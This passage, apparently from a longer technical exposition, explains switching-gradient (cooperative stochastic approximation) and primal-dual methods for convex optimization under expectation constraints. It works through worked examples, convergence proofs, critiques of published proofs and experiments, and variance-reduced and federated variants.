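| 3 | 1.013 | 0.013 | objective | 0.013 | 1.009 |
| 4 | 1.009 | 0.009 | objective | −1.991 | 1.507 |
| 5 | 1.507 | 0.636 | constraint | 1.507 | 1.130 |
| 6 | 1.130 | 0.139 | constraint | 1.130 | 0.848 |

At steps 3 and 4, the point slightly exceeds the limit but is within the tolerance, so the method still takes objective steps. The draw at step 4 moves the point from 1.009 to 1.507, and the method needs two constraint steps to bring it back.

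The objective steps started from 0.800, 1.013 and 1.009, which average 0.941. At 0.941, the objective is 1.061, which leaves an optimality gap of 0.061, and g is −0.058, which satisfies the limit. The average of all six points is 1.135, where g is 0.144 and exceeds the tolerance. This is why CSA leaves out the points where it took constraint steps and averages only those that passed the test.

### Why it works

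The proof measures progress by the distance to the solution, because a step that raises the function can still bring the point closer to x\*. Suppose for now that both the constraint and the slopes of the objective are exact, and keep γ and η constant. Let d_k be the distance from x_k to x\*. Expanding the square for the point x_k − γh_k, and using the fact that projection onto a convex set never moves a point further from any member of that set, gives

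d²_{k+1} ≤ d²_k − 2γ⟨h_k, x_k − x\*⟩ + γ²|h_k|².

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which in one dimension is ordinary multiplication. The middle term is the progress towards x\*. The last term is the error from taking a finite step, and it is small when γ is small.

Convexity guarantees a minimum amount of progress. Since g lies on or above its tangent at x_k, and g(x\*) ≤ 0,

⟨g′(x_k), x_k − x\*⟩ ≥ g(x_k) − g(x\*) ≥ g(x_k) > η

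on every constraint step. The same reasoning for the objective gives ⟨f′(x_k), x_k − x\*⟩ ≥ f(x_k) − f\* on every objective step. This can be negative, but only at a point that beats the best permitted value, which means a point that breaks the limit.

Now add up the inequalities for all N steps. The distances cancel in pairs, except for the first and the last. Let n_F and n_G be the numbers of objective and constraint steps, and let M_F and M_G bound the size of the two kinds of gradient. (With noise, M_F² and M_G² bound the average squared size.) Let D_X² be half the largest squared distance between two points of X. After dividing by 2,

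γη n_G + γ Σ_{k in B} (f(x_k) − f\*) ≤ D_X² + ½γ²(n_F M_F² + n_G M_G²).

Lan and Zhou choose

γ = D_X / (√N (M_F + M_G)) and η = 4 D_X (M_F + M_G) / √N.

With these values γη = 4D_X²/N, and the right side is at most 1.5 D_X². There are two cases.

If at least half of the steps are constraint steps, the first term on the left is at least 2D_X². This exceeds the right side, so the sum over objective steps must be negative. Therefore there is at least one objective step, and the average of f over these steps is below f\*. By convexity, f(x̄) is no higher than that average, so x̄ has a lower objective value than the solution.

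If more than half of the steps are objective steps, we can drop the first term because it is nonnegative. Dividing by γn_F, which is more than γN/2, then bounds the average gap over the objective steps by 3D_X(M_F + M_G)/√N. Again, f(x̄) is no higher than the average.

The bound on the violation takes one line. Every point in the average has g(x_k) ≤ η, so by convexity g(x̄) ≤ η. Lan and Zhou round the 3 up to 4, which gives the same bound for both quantities:

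E[f(x̄)] − f\* ≤ 4D_X(M_F + M_G)/√N and g(x̄) ≤ 4D_X(M_F + M_G)/√N.

The expectation in the first bound comes from the noise in the objective's gradients. The method tests the constraint before it draws ξ_k, so the error in each sampled gradient averages to zero and the summed inequality holds on average. Lan and Zhou apply the two cases as if the set B were fixed, although it depends on earlier draws. *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints* (2019) found several gaps in their analysis and gave a new proof of the 1/√N rate. Lan and Zhou note that this rate matches the best possible one for convex problems with exact gradients and functional constraints, so it probably cannot be improved without further assumptions. If f and g are strongly convex, other step sizes improve the rate to 1/N.

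### What the constants mean in the example

For the one-variable example, X is the interval from 0 to 2, so the largest squared distance is 4 and D_X = √2. The average squared slope of the objective is (x − 2)² + 1, which is at most 5, so M_F = √5. The slope of g is at most 2, so M_G = 2. The bound is therefore

4√2(√5 + 2)/√N ≈ 24/√N.

A guarantee of 0.1 for both the gap and the violation needs about 57,400 steps, and a guarantee of 0.01 needs about 5.7 million.

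For short runs, the theorem gives no useful limit on constraint violation. The largest value of g on X is 1.5, and the prescribed tolerance stays above 1.5 until N reaches 256. With fewer steps, every point passes the test and the constraint has no effect. The run above therefore used a hand-picked tolerance.

Over 57,400 steps, the step size would be about 0.0014 and the tolerance 0.1, which allows x up to √1.2 ≈ 1.095. Starting from x = 0, the run would reach this boundary after roughly 570 steps and then hover there, because objective steps push x up and constraint steps push it back. It would return a point near 1.09, where g is about 0.09 and the objective about 0.92, so the violation would be nearly as large as the theorem allows. A tolerance in CSA works much like a looser limit, and one shouldn't expect the output to satisfy the original constraint by luck.

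A user who can't accept any violation can tighten the limit by η and apply CSA to g(x) + η ≤ 0. The test g(x) + η ≤ η is then the same as g(x) ≤ 0, which is Polyak's original test, and every returned point satisfies the true limit as long as g is exact. However, the guarantee now compares the output with the best point under the tightened limit. In the example with η = 0.1, that point is 0.894 and its objective value is 1.11, compared with 1 under the original limit.

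Tightening also requires a point that satisfies the constraint strictly, and the earlier problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0 on the interval from −1 to 1 has none. With a tolerance of zero, a step size of 0.1 and a start at x = 1, each constraint step multiplies x by 0.8. Since x never reaches zero, the test never succeeds, so the method takes no objective steps and has nothing to return. With a positive tolerance CSA works, and the theorem applies because its proof does not use Slater's condition.

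But the guarantee is weaker than it looks in such a problem, because it limits only how far the objective can lie above f\*. With η = 0.01, the test accepts every x between −0.1 and 0.1, so the method may return a point near −0.1, where the objective is about 0.1 lower than at any permitted point. If a multiplier λ\* exists, f\* is at most f(x̄) + λ\* g(x̄), so the objective can't fall below f\* by more than λ\*η.

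The figure of 57,400 owes more to generous constants than to noise. *Advances in Low-Memory Subgradient Optimization* (2019) analyses a switching method with exact gradients and bounds its number of steps by

2 max(M_f², M_g²) Θ₀² / ε²,

where Θ₀² bounds half the squared distance from the start to the solution. For the example, starting from 0 and knowing only the size of X, one can take M_f = M_g = 2 and Θ₀² = 2. An accuracy of 0.1 then needs 1,600 steps. The noise in the example raises the bound on the objective's squared slope only from 4 to 5, so it can hardly explain a factor of 36. Most of the difference comes from how the two proofs count and how the methods choose their steps.

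Lan and Zhou also give a version whose step size and tolerance don't depend on the length of the run. Both shrink in proportion to 1/√k at step k, and the method averages only the points from objective steps in the second half of the run. In the example, the bounds become about 32/√N for the gap and 34/√N for the violation. Guaranteeing 0.1 for both therefore takes twice as many steps as before, but the average leaves out the early points, when the tolerance was still wide.

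The bound applies to the average gap over many runs, but most users will run the method once. By a simple argument, a number of steps proportional to 1/(ε²Λ²) is enough to keep the gap below ε with probability 1 − Λ, so cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% multiplies the steps by 100. If very large sampled gradients are rare enough, Lan and Zhou reduce this to (log(1/Λ))²/ε², and the same cut multiplies the steps by only 4. The example meets this condition because its sampled slopes never exceed 3 in size.

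### Where the multiplier went

CSA has no weight to set, but the multiplier is still there in the proportions of the two kinds of step. While a run hovers near the edge, the pushes from the two functions must roughly cancel:

n_F f′(x) + n_G g′(x) ≈ 0, or f′(x) + (n_G/n_F) g′(x) ≈ 0.

The same condition defines the multiplier, with λ\* in place of n_G/n_F. In the run of 57,400 steps, the slopes near the edge are −0.905 and 1.095, so n_G/n_F settles at about 0.83, the multiplier for the limit loosened by 0.1, and the method spends about 55% of its steps on the objective. As N grows and the tolerance shrinks, the ratio approaches 1, the multiplier of the original problem.

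The advantage is clearest in the earlier problem that no fixed weight could solve, with f(x) = −x and g(x) = x − 1 on the interval from 0 to 2. With a step size of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05, a CSA run starting at 0 climbs to 1.0 and then takes an objective step to 1.1. There g is 0.1, which exceeds the tolerance, so CSA takes a constraint step back to 1.0, and the cycle repeats. The average of the points from which it takes objective steps approaches the solution, 1.

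Methods that update a multiplier often need a bound on its size, which comes from Slater's condition. Lan and Zhou stress the practical advantages of CSA, which needs no such bound and computes one gradient per step instead of two. *Advances in Low-Memory Subgradient Optimization* shows that, in the exact case with several constraints, one can still reconstruct approximate multipliers after the run and use them to estimate how much each constraint worsens the optimal value.

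The rule makes the method sensitive to units. If an engineer measures lateness in seconds instead of minutes, the slope of g becomes 60 times as large, and so does every constraint step. *humancompatible.train* (2025), a software package for training under constraints, and *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) use separate step sizes for the objective and the constraint in their work on neural networks. Both describe the version by Huang and Lin (2023), which applies to weakly convex functions, meaning functions that become convex when one adds a large enough multiple of the squared distance. With unequal step sizes, n_G/n_F no longer approximates the multiplier unless one scales each count by its step size. *Unified High-Probability Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Estimation* (2026) keeps the switching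 rule but changes how the method estimates the constraint value, with the aim of using fewer samples.

### The portfolio experiment

Lan and Zhou tested CSA on a portfolio problem in which the investor minimises the expected loss while keeping the CVaR at level 95% at or below zero. The threshold t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula can be any number, which would make X unbounded and D_X infinite. Lan and Zhou therefore restricted t to an interval that they computed from the means and standard deviations of the losses.

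Lan and Zhou used four problems. Three had randomly generated return models, with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 stocks. The fourth used the 95 S&P 100 stocks from Wang and Ahmed's study, with means and covariances from monthly data for 1996 to 2002. At each step CSA tested the constraint on 100 samples. Sampling took little computation because the model gives the distribution of the whole portfolio's return, so one can draw that return directly instead of drawing one for every stock. Lan and Zhou then evaluated each finished portfolio on 50,000 samples.

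The paper compared CSA with sample average approximation (SAA) with a sample of size N. It solved the sampled problem with Polyak's method, which was originally designed for exact functions like the ones in that problem. A linear programming solver had taken thousands of times as long as CSA on a problem with 500 stocks.

The longest runs gave the following results. A negative loss is a gain, and the constraint value should be at most zero.

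| Problem | N | Loss, CSA | Loss, SAA | Constraint, CSA | Constraint, SAA | Seconds, CSA | Seconds, SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 stocks | 5,000 | −4.984 | −4.977 | 2.86 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 259 |
| 1,000 stocks | 5,000 | −4.949 | −4.977 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 4.0 | 1,524 |
| 2,000 stocks | 5,000 | −4.859 | −4.727 | 82.7 | 94.5 | 27 | 3,697 |
| 95 S&P stocks | 10,000 | −3.560 | −3.559 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1,462 |

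CSA was about 140 to 1,000 times faster than SAA on these runs, which is a strong result even though it depends partly on the solver chosen for SAA. Time is a fairer comparison than N, because N counts different things for the two methods. At equal N, CSA drew far more samples, since its constraint test alone used 100 per step.

Lan and Zhou also conclude that CSA's solutions are at least as good as SAA's, but the evidence is mixed. With 500 stocks, SAA had the smaller violation at every sample size tested. With 1,000 stocks, CSA broke the limit by less than half as much as SAA at N = 500 (27.7 against 60.4), but this advantage was gone by N = 5,000, and CSA's expected gain was lower throughout. On the S&P stocks, CSA had the smaller violation at every N.

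The larger problem is that almost none of these portfolios meet the limit. Only one of CSA's 17 portfolios across the four problems, the last in the table, has a constraint value below zero, and none of SAA's does. If two portfolios exceed a risk limit by different amounts, an investor learns little from comparing their returns, because the higher return may come from taking more risk.

The runs also don't test the theorem, because Lan and Zhou multiplied the prescribed step size by 0.5 and the tolerance by 0.005 or 0.05, factors they chose from pilot runs. In the proof above, the first of the two cases requires γη to be more than 2D_X²/N, and the theorem sets it to 4D_X²/N. Tuning reduces γη to between 0.01 and 0.1 times D_X²/N. The tuning makes sense, since the prescribed tolerance would have been far too wide. But a practitioner who does the same loses the theorem's guarantee, even if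 the method seems to work well.

### When the constraint concerns the parameters

In some problems the constraint applies to one set of unknowns and the objective to another. For example, a classifier may rely on a measure of distance between data points that should agree with known similarities. The usual approach is to learn the distance measure first and then train the classifier with it, which requires going through all the data again when new data arrive.

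For this case Lan and Zhou developed a variant that they call cooperative stochastic parameter approximation (CSPA). The parameters x, here the distance measure, have to satisfy E[G(x, ξ)] ≤ 0. The decision y, here the classifier, should minimise an expected loss that depends on both x and y. Each iteration updates only one of them:

- CSPA keeps a running weighted average of the constraint values it has observed at the parameter points so far.
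- If this average is above the tolerance, it takes a constraint step on x and leaves y alone.
- Otherwise it leaves x alone and takes an objective step on y, using the average of all the parameter points so far in place of x.

The running average reuses old samples, so the test needs no batch of new ones. At the end, CSPA picks one of its objective steps at random, with probability proportional to the step size, and returns the pair of x and y from that step. Lan and Zhou prove a rate of 1/√N, the same as for CSA. Their result guarantees that y is nearly the best choice for the returned x, but not that x is the best among all parameters that satisfy the constraint.

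They tested CSPA on two classification problems, in 100 and 200 dimensions, and evaluated the results on 10,000 test samples. To select the output, they drew five random pairs rather than one, added the final pair, kept the three with the smallest constraint values and chose the one with the lowest objective. In 100 dimensions, the test loss fell from 1.04 after 100 iterations to 0.10 after 1,000. In 200 dimensions, it fell from 0.70 after 100 iterations to 0.14 after 5,000.

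Lan and Zhou read these results as showing that the distance measure and the classifier improve together. In 200 dimensions the constraint value fell from 1.13 to 0.99, but in 100 dimensions it went from 3.07 to 3.08, so all of the measured improvement there came from the classifier. They did not run the two-stage approach, so their experiments don't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by learning both at once.

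## Constraints known only through samples

In the one-variable example so far, the constraint had no noise, so the test in cooperative stochastic approximation (CSA) always gave the right answer. Suppose now that each reading of the constraint is

G(x, ζ) = ½(x² − 1) + ζ, with ζ = +1 or −1 equally likely.

The solution is still x = 1. At that point g is 0, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the method should take an objective step. But if it tests the constraint on a single reading, which is either +1 or −1, it takes a constraint step half the time.

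The same problem occurs at every x from 0 to about 1.79. With one reading per test, a reading with ζ = +1 fails and a reading with ζ = −1 passes, so the sign of ζ alone decides which step the method takes. The two signs are equally likely, so over many small steps the switching method descends f + g with equal weights, just like the fixed penalty from the first section, and hovers near x = 1. This is the right answer only because the multiplier in this example is 1. If we tighten the limit to x ≤ ½, the run still hovers near 1 and violates the new constraint by 0.375.

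Averaging J readings reduces the standard error to 1/√J. Two standard errors equal 0.05 when J = 1,600, and at x = 1 the average then exceeds the tolerance of 0.1 only about once in 30,000 tests. Where g is very close to 0.1, the test can still give the wrong result however large J is, but these mistakes do little harm. If every estimate is within e of the true value, objective steps start only from points with g(x_k) ≤ η + e, and constraint steps only from points with g(x_k) > η − e. The proof in the previous section still works if the tolerance is raised by e, and the bound on the violation then grows by 2e.

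So the method needs estimates that are accurate to about the accuracy it is aiming for, at every step. The threshold is what makes this necessary, because it turns errors that average to zero into wrong decisions that don't. (A primal-dual method adds the reading to its multiplier instead, so the errors can cancel over many steps and one reading per step is enough.)

### What a reliable test costs

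Lan and Zhou work out the cost in their Theorem 11. They assume that very large errors are rare, both in the sampled gradients and in the constraint readings, and write σ for the typical size of a reading's error. M is the larger of M_F and M_G. For a chance of failure Λ, they set

γ = D_X/(M√N) and η = 4MD_X/√N + 2qσ/√J,

where q is large enough that N exp(−q²/3) ≤ Λ. The factor q is there because the estimate has to be good at all N steps, and it grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of log(N/Λ). With probability at least 1 − Λ, the violation is then at most

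4MD_X/√N + 3qσ/√J.

The first term comes from the finite number of steps and the second from the noise in the test. Both fall below a target ε only if N and J each grow like 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The method draws J readings at each of N steps, so the total number of readings grows like 1/ε⁴. Making ε ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many readings, compared with 100 times as many steps when the constraint can be computed exactly.

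In the example, σ = 1, M = 3 and D_X = √2. Lan and Zhou's formulas call for about 1.3 million steps, with about 48,000 readings each, to keep the violation to at most 0.1 with probability 95% and the optimality gap to at most 0.1 with probability about 90%. That is some 63 billion readings for a problem with one unknown. The number of steps is much larger than the 57,400 of the previous section because the theorem now covers a single run instead of an average over runs and because its constants are loose, not because of the noise in the constraint.

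Running the method this way is impractical. In their portfolio experiment, Lan and Zhou used only 100 samples per test, which gives a standard error of one tenth of the standard deviation of a single sample.

### Which steps were objective steps?

The proof of Theorem 11 has the same gap as the proof of the simpler bound, because it treats the set B of objective steps as independent of the path of the run. Kinjal Basu and Preetam Nandy of LinkedIn raised this objection in *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints*.

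The six-step run from the previous section shows why this matters. Step 4 was an objective step from 1.009. The draw ξ = +1 moved the point to 1.507, which failed the test, so step 5 was a constraint step. The other draw would have moved the point to 1.007, which would have passed. So if we know the starting point and the types of both steps, we can infer that the draw at step 4 was +1. The error in the sampled gradient averages to zero before the draw, but not once we fix B, so a proof that fixes B and then averages over the noise has a gap.

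### One sample for the whole run

Basu and Nandy also changed the algorithm to handle several constraints g₁, …, g_m. If all the estimated constraint values are within their tolerances, it takes an objective step. Otherwise it picks one of the violated constraints at random and takes a step on that one. The proof works for any choice, because a short enough step on any constraint that exceeds its tolerance brings the point closer to the solution on average.

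The second change is to draw L samples for each constraint at the start and use them for every test, instead of drawing J new samples at every step. With L = 1,600, this reduces the number of constraint samples in a run of 57,400 steps from 92 million to 1,600.

The difficulty with reuse is that the points of the run depend on the sample. An estimate that is accurate at any point chosen in advance may be poor at the points where the run ends up, because errors in the sample helped to steer it there. Basu and Nandy therefore bound the largest error over all of X at once:

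E[max over x in X of |Ĝ(x) − g(x)|] ≤ C/√L for some constant C.

This holds if X is closed and bounded and G(x, ξ) doesn't change too abruptly with x. It is easy to verify in the example, because the error is the average of the L values of ζ and is the same at every x. By their theorem, the expected gap is then of order 1/√N, and the expected value of each constraint is at most of order 1/√N + 1/√L. If L is proportional to N, the second bound is also of order 1/√N.

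Reusing samples brings back a weakness of sample average approximation, since more steps won't correct an error in the sampled limit. It also doesn't necessarily reduce the computation, because the method still has to evaluate G on all L samples at each new point, so it again needs about 1/ε⁴ evaluations. The exception is a constraint whose average has a simple formula. If G(x, ξ) is linear in x, for instance, the method can average the coefficients once and use only those averages from then on.

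The application at LinkedIn is of this linear kind. A social network wants to choose the minimum gap between successive adverts for each group of members to maximize revenue while keeping other measures, such as click-through rates, within limits. The unknowns are the probabilities of assigning each setting to each group. Basu and Nandy simulated a simplified version with 100 unknowns between 0 and 1, and compared their algorithm with an earlier one by Yu, Neely and Wei. The two performed about equally well with little noise, and Basu and Nandy's did better with a lot.

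However, the constraint never binds in these simulations. Its coefficients all have negative means and no unknown can be negative, so every permitted value of the unknowns satisfies the constraint on average. The best solution sets all 100 unknowns to 1. The experiment therefore measures how well a method ignores samples that wrongly suggest a violation, but not how closely it keeps to a binding constraint. Both algorithms failed to converge in a further test with positive means, which Basu and Nandy call infeasible. That problem does have one feasible point, with all unknowns equal to zero.

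### A problem with the new proof

How do Basu and Nandy deal with the random set B? Let S be the sum of the gaps f(x_k) − f\* over the objective steps, and n the number of those steps. The average gap is S/n, and both S and n are random. They separate the two with a correlation inequality,

E[S/n] ≤ E[S] · E[1/n],

and justify it by saying that f(x_k) − f\* is never negative.

That is false at points that slightly exceed the limit. At x = 1.05 in the example, the objective is 0.951, which is below f\* = 1, and g is 0.051, which is within the tolerance. CSA spends most of a long run at such points. Taking x\* to be the unconstrained minimizer of f, x = 2, would make the gaps non-negative, but g(x\*) would then be 1.5, and other steps of the proof need g(x\*) ≤ 0.

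The inequality can fail as a result. Suppose every objective step starts from a point with a gap of −0.05, and a run has one or three objective steps with equal probability. The left side is then −0.05. On the right side, E[S] is −0.1 and E[1/n] is ⅔, so their product is about −0.067, which is too low to be an upper bound. The inequality can fail even if all gaps are non-negative. If half of the runs have one objective step with a gap of 10, and the other half have ten objective steps with no gap, the left side is 5 and the right side is 2.75.

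The next line of the proof has a simpler error. It bounds E[1/n] from above by 1/E[n] because it treats 1/n as concave. For positive n, 1/n is convex, so 1/E[n] is a lower bound. For example, if one and three steps are equally likely, E[1/n] is ⅔ and 1/E[n] is ½.

So Basu and Nandy were right about the gap in the earlier proof, but theirs doesn't close it. This does not mean that the rate is wrong. One can avoid the whole difficulty by reasoning about each run separately, which is how a theorem in *Unified High-Probability Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Estimation* (2026) is set up. It assumes that f and g are convex, that X has a largest distance D between two points, and that no sampled gradient is larger than M. The samples for the gradients must be separate from those for the test. If all estimates of the constraint are within e of the truth with probability at least 1 − Λ/2,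 the tolerance is

η = D²/(2γN) + γM²/2 + (2DM/√N)√(2 log(4/Λ)) + e.

The first two terms are familiar from CSA, and the third allows for unusually large errors in the sampled gradients. Then, with probability at least 1 − Λ, the gap is at most η and the violation is at most η + e.

To see why, take a run in which neither the gradients nor the estimates are unusually bad. Adding up the progress over all steps, as before, gives

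Σ over objective steps of (f(x_k) − f\*) + Σ over constraint steps of g(x_k) ≤ N(η − e).

Every constraint step has g(x_k) > η − e. If all N steps were constraint steps, the left side would exceed the right side, so there is at least one objective step. Since each constraint step contributes more than its share of the total, the objective steps have an average gap of at most η − e. The argument does not depend on which steps were objective steps, and it allows negative gaps.

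It also works for Basu and Nandy's fixed sample, because it requires only a bound on the estimates' error that holds throughout the run. In the example, with Λ = 5%, about 690,000 steps and a single set of about 8,000 constraint readings keep both the gap and the violation below 0.1. Lan and Zhou's formulas required 63 billion readings. The example favors the fixed sample because the noise is the same at every x, but most of the saving comes from not taking a new set of readings at each step.

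### Updating the estimate as the point moves

If the constraint isn't linear, or the data arrive one at a time, a fixed sample may take too much computation to evaluate or be impossible to store. But consecutive iterates are close together, so the last estimate of the constraint is still nearly right. The *Unified High-Probability Analysis* studies several ways to reuse this estimate at the next iterate.

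The simplest is momentum, which mixes each new reading into the old estimate v_{k−1}:

v_k = (1 − β) G(x_k, ξ_k) + β v_{k−1}.

With β = 0.99, a new reading gets a weight of 1%. The estimate behaves like an average over the last hundred or so readings, so it is much less noisy than a single one, but it lags behind when the point moves. A method called STORM corrects for the movement by evaluating the same random event at the old point as well:

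v_k = G(x_k, ξ_k) + β (v_{k−1} − G(x_{k−1}, ξ_k)).

Suppose the run moves from x = 1, where g is 0 and the estimate is 0.02, to x = 1.1, where g is 0.105. The new draw is ζ = +1, so the readings are 1.105 at the new point and 1 at the old one. The momentum estimate is 0.031, which is within a tolerance of 0.1 although the true value is not. The STORM estimate is 0.135, which correctly exceeds the tolerance. Both readings are too high by 1, and STORM removes most of this error by using the difference between them.

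The lag determines how many samples momentum needs. To reduce the noise to about ε, the estimate has to average over roughly 1/ε² steps. During those steps g must not change by more than ε, so the step size can be only about ε³. At that step size, the run needs about 1/ε⁴ steps to get close to the solution. Momentum can use one sample per step throughout, but the total number of samples is the same as for Lan and Zhou, apart from logarithmic factors.

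With STORM, the movement of the iterates causes no lag, but the noise in the differences G(x_k, ξ_k) − G(x_{k−1}, ξ_k) accumulates. This noise is proportional to the step size and partly cancels. Over 1/ε² steps it adds up to about 1/ε times the step size, so a step size of about ε² is small enough, and the run takes about 1/ε³ steps. For ε = 0.01, this is a million steps instead of a hundred million, before constants and logarithms. The same rate holds for PAGE and SPIDER, which keep β at 1 and occasionally restart from a large fresh batch, PAGE at random times and SPIDER on a schedule. It also holds for versions that use the derivative of G to correct for the movement.

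The faster rate needs stronger assumptions. For STORM, PAGE and SPIDER, the noise in the differences must shrink in proportion to the distance between the two points, and very large values must be rare. This holds for many smooth constraints but fails if G jumps, as it would if it recorded whether a parcel was late. The user must also be able to evaluate the same random event at two different decisions. This is easy with stored data, but in reinforcement learning it takes a controllable simulator or a statistical correction, because the trajectory depends on the policy. Setting the tolerance in any of these versions also requires knowing the error bound e in advance, and e depends on constants that are rarely known.

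The paper presents 1/ε³ as the first improvement on 1/ε⁴ for expectation constraints. That seems fair for the number of evaluations in switching methods with a general constraint, but the fixed sample already needs only about 1/ε² draws.

### Many clients, each with its own limit

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as hospitals or robots. A model that is safe on average across clients may still be unsafe for one of them. In *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) therefore minimise the largest expected loss of any client and require every client's constraint value to be at most zero. They chose a switching method partly because a separate multiplier for each client would go out of date whenever that client was offline.

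Polyak's method merges constraints by taking the largest value, which works badly when the values are noisy estimates. If 100 clients all have a true value of 0 and their estimates have a standard error of 0.025, the largest estimate will typically be about 0.06. The client with the largest estimate also changes from step to step, so the gradient changes abruptly.

Luo and colleagues replace the maximum with a weighted average. Client i gets a softmax weight, proportional to exp(αĜ_i), where Ĝ_i is its estimated constraint value. A larger α concentrates the weight on the clients with the highest estimates. With α = 92, two clients with estimates of 0.10 and 0.09 get 72% and 28%, and a third with an estimate of 0 would get almost nothing. If the weighted average of the estimates is above a threshold, the method takes a constraint step along the weighted average of the clients' constraint gradients.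 Otherwise it takes an objective step, with weights computed in the same way from the estimated losses. The method therefore has to estimate the objective's value too, while CSA needs only the objective's gradient.

The weighted average is never above the largest estimate, and is below it by at most log(n)/α for n clients. With 100 clients and α = 92, the gap is at most 0.05. Luo and colleagues allow for this gap by setting the threshold to half the accuracy they want.

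The number of samples per client still grows like 1/ε⁴, because the method draws a fresh batch for every test. The improvement is in the logarithmic factor, which is (log(1/Λ))⁴ in Lan and Zhou's total and log(1/Λ) · log(1/(εΛ)) in the new one. At ε = 0.01, cutting the chance of failure Λ from 10% to 0.1% increases the first factor 81-fold and the second only fivefold.

These results assume that every client takes part in every round. If only m randomly chosen clients do, the worst one is often absent, and the error bound gets an extra term roughly proportional to s/m when m is a small share of all clients. Here s describes how isolated the worst client is: for any t up to s, at least a fraction t/s of all clients must be within t of the worst. If the clients are spread evenly, s is about the distance between the best and the worst. But if one client in a thousand exceeds the limit by 1 and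 all the others are exactly at the limit, s has to be 1,000, and even with 100 clients in each round the extra term is larger than the violation being bounded.

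## Primal-dual methods

A primal-dual method minimises the weighted sum f + λg from the first section, but corrects the weight as it goes. At each step it draws one sample ξ_k and makes two moves:

x_{k+1} = P_X(x_k − γ [F′(x_k, ξ_k) + λ_k G′(x_k, ξ_k)]),

λ_{k+1} = max(λ_k + γ G(x_k, ξ_k), 0).

Primal-dual methods use two updates. The first takes a stochastic gradient step on the Lagrangian with respect to the primal variables. The second raises the multiplier when the sampled constraint value is above the limit and lowers it when the value is below. It also keeps the multiplier nonnegative, because a negative multiplier would reward violations.

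In the one-variable example, with exact slopes and readings, a step size of 0.5 and a start at x = 0.8 and λ = 0, the first eight steps are:

| Step | x | g(x) | λ | Slope of f + λg | Next x | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | −0.180 | 0 | −1.200 | 1.400 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.400 | 0.480 | 0 | −0.600 | 1.700 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 1.700 | 0.945 | 0.240 | 0.108 | 1.646 | 0.713 |
| 4 | 1.646 | 0.855 | 0.713 | 0.819 | 1.237 | 1.140 |
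| 5 | 1.237 | 0.265 | 1.140 | 0.646 | 0.914 | 1.272 |
| 6 | 0.914 | −0.083 | 1.272 | 0.076 | 0.876 | 1.231 |
| 7 | 0.876 | −0.117 | 1.231 | −0.047 | 0.899 | 1.172 |
| 8 | 0.899 | −0.096 | 1.172 | −0.047 | 0.922 | 1.125 |

At first the multiplier λ is zero and x moves toward the unconstrained minimum at 2. While x is above the limit, λ increases, overshoots 1, and pushes x back below the limit. Then λ decreases. After 14 steps, x and λ are both within 0.01 of their correct value, 1.

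### Why one reading is enough

Suppose each reading of the constraint again has noise of ±1. A switching method that tested single readings weighted f and g equally, whatever the limit, so it stayed near x = 1 even when the limit was x ≤ ½. A primal-dual method avoids this problem. At x = 1, readings for the limit x ≤ ½ average 0.375, so λ keeps rising until they average zero, which happens at x = ½, where λ = 3.

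The reason is that λ adds the readings up. If the cut-off at zero never comes into play and λ starts at zero, then

average reading over N steps = λ_{N+1} / (γN).

The noise in the average reading has a standard error of 1/√N. With γ = 0.01 and N = 10,000, λ ends near 1, so the readings average 0.01 and the true constraint values average about 0.01, give or take 0.01. The individual points are much worse, because even after the run has settled, x fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and λ fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.12. This is the first reason to return the average of the points rather than the last point.

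The second reason applies even without noise. For f(x) = −x and g(x) = x − 1, the problem for which no fixed weight works, x rises when λ is below 1 and λ rises when x is above 1. The pair (x, λ) therefore circles (1, 1) without approaching it. With a step size of 0.1, its distance from (1, 1) grows by about 37% on each turn of 63 steps. A run that starts at (1, 0.8) is 0.51 away from the solution after three turns, but its x values average 0.98. By contrast, the eight points in the table above average 1.18, and the last is much closer to the solution because the average still includes the early overshoot.

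### From the saddle point to two bounds

The solution (x\*, λ\*) is a saddle point, meaning that x\* minimises L(x, λ\*) over x and λ\* maximises L(x\*, λ) over λ ≥ 0. The proof measures progress by the gap L(x_k, λ) − L(x\*, λ_k) for any fixed λ ≥ 0.

As in the proof for cooperative stochastic approximation (CSA), one expands the squared distance to x\* after each step, and here also the squared distance from λ_k to λ. The Lagrangian is convex in x and linear in λ, so the two expansions together bound the gap. Akhtar, Bedi and Rajawat (2020), in *Conservative Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints*, prove a version of this step. Summing over N steps, with D the largest distance between two points of X, gives

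average of E[L(x_k, λ) − L(x\*, λ_k)] ≤ (D² + λ²)/(2γN) + γS²/2.

Here S² bounds the expected squared norm of the sampled gradient F′ + λ_k G′ plus the expected square of the sampled constraint value G. The sampling errors average to zero because x_k and λ_k depend only on earlier samples, so the new sample ξ_k is independent of both. In particular, E[λ_k G(x\*, ξ_k)] = E[λ_k] g(x\*), which is at most zero. This holds even with a single sample of the constraint, however noisy.

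Therefore L(x\*, λ_k) contributes at most f\* on average. With x̄ the average of all the points, convexity gives

E[f(x̄)] − f\* + λ E[g(x̄)] ≤ (D² + λ²)/(2γN) + γS²/2.

Setting λ = 0 bounds the optimality gap. For the constraint, set λ = λ\* + 1. The objective can't fall far below f\* without a violation, since f(x̄) + λ\* g(x̄) ≥ f\* at every x̄ in X. Substituting this leaves

E[g(x̄)] ≤ (D² + (λ\* + 1)²)/(2γN) + γS²/2.

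With γ proportional to 1/√N, both bounds decrease as 1/√N. If we know only that f(x̄) is at least f\* minus some constant, the same inequality gives a bound of order N^(−1/4) on the constraint violation. Akhtar and colleagues list this rate for an earlier saddle-point method.

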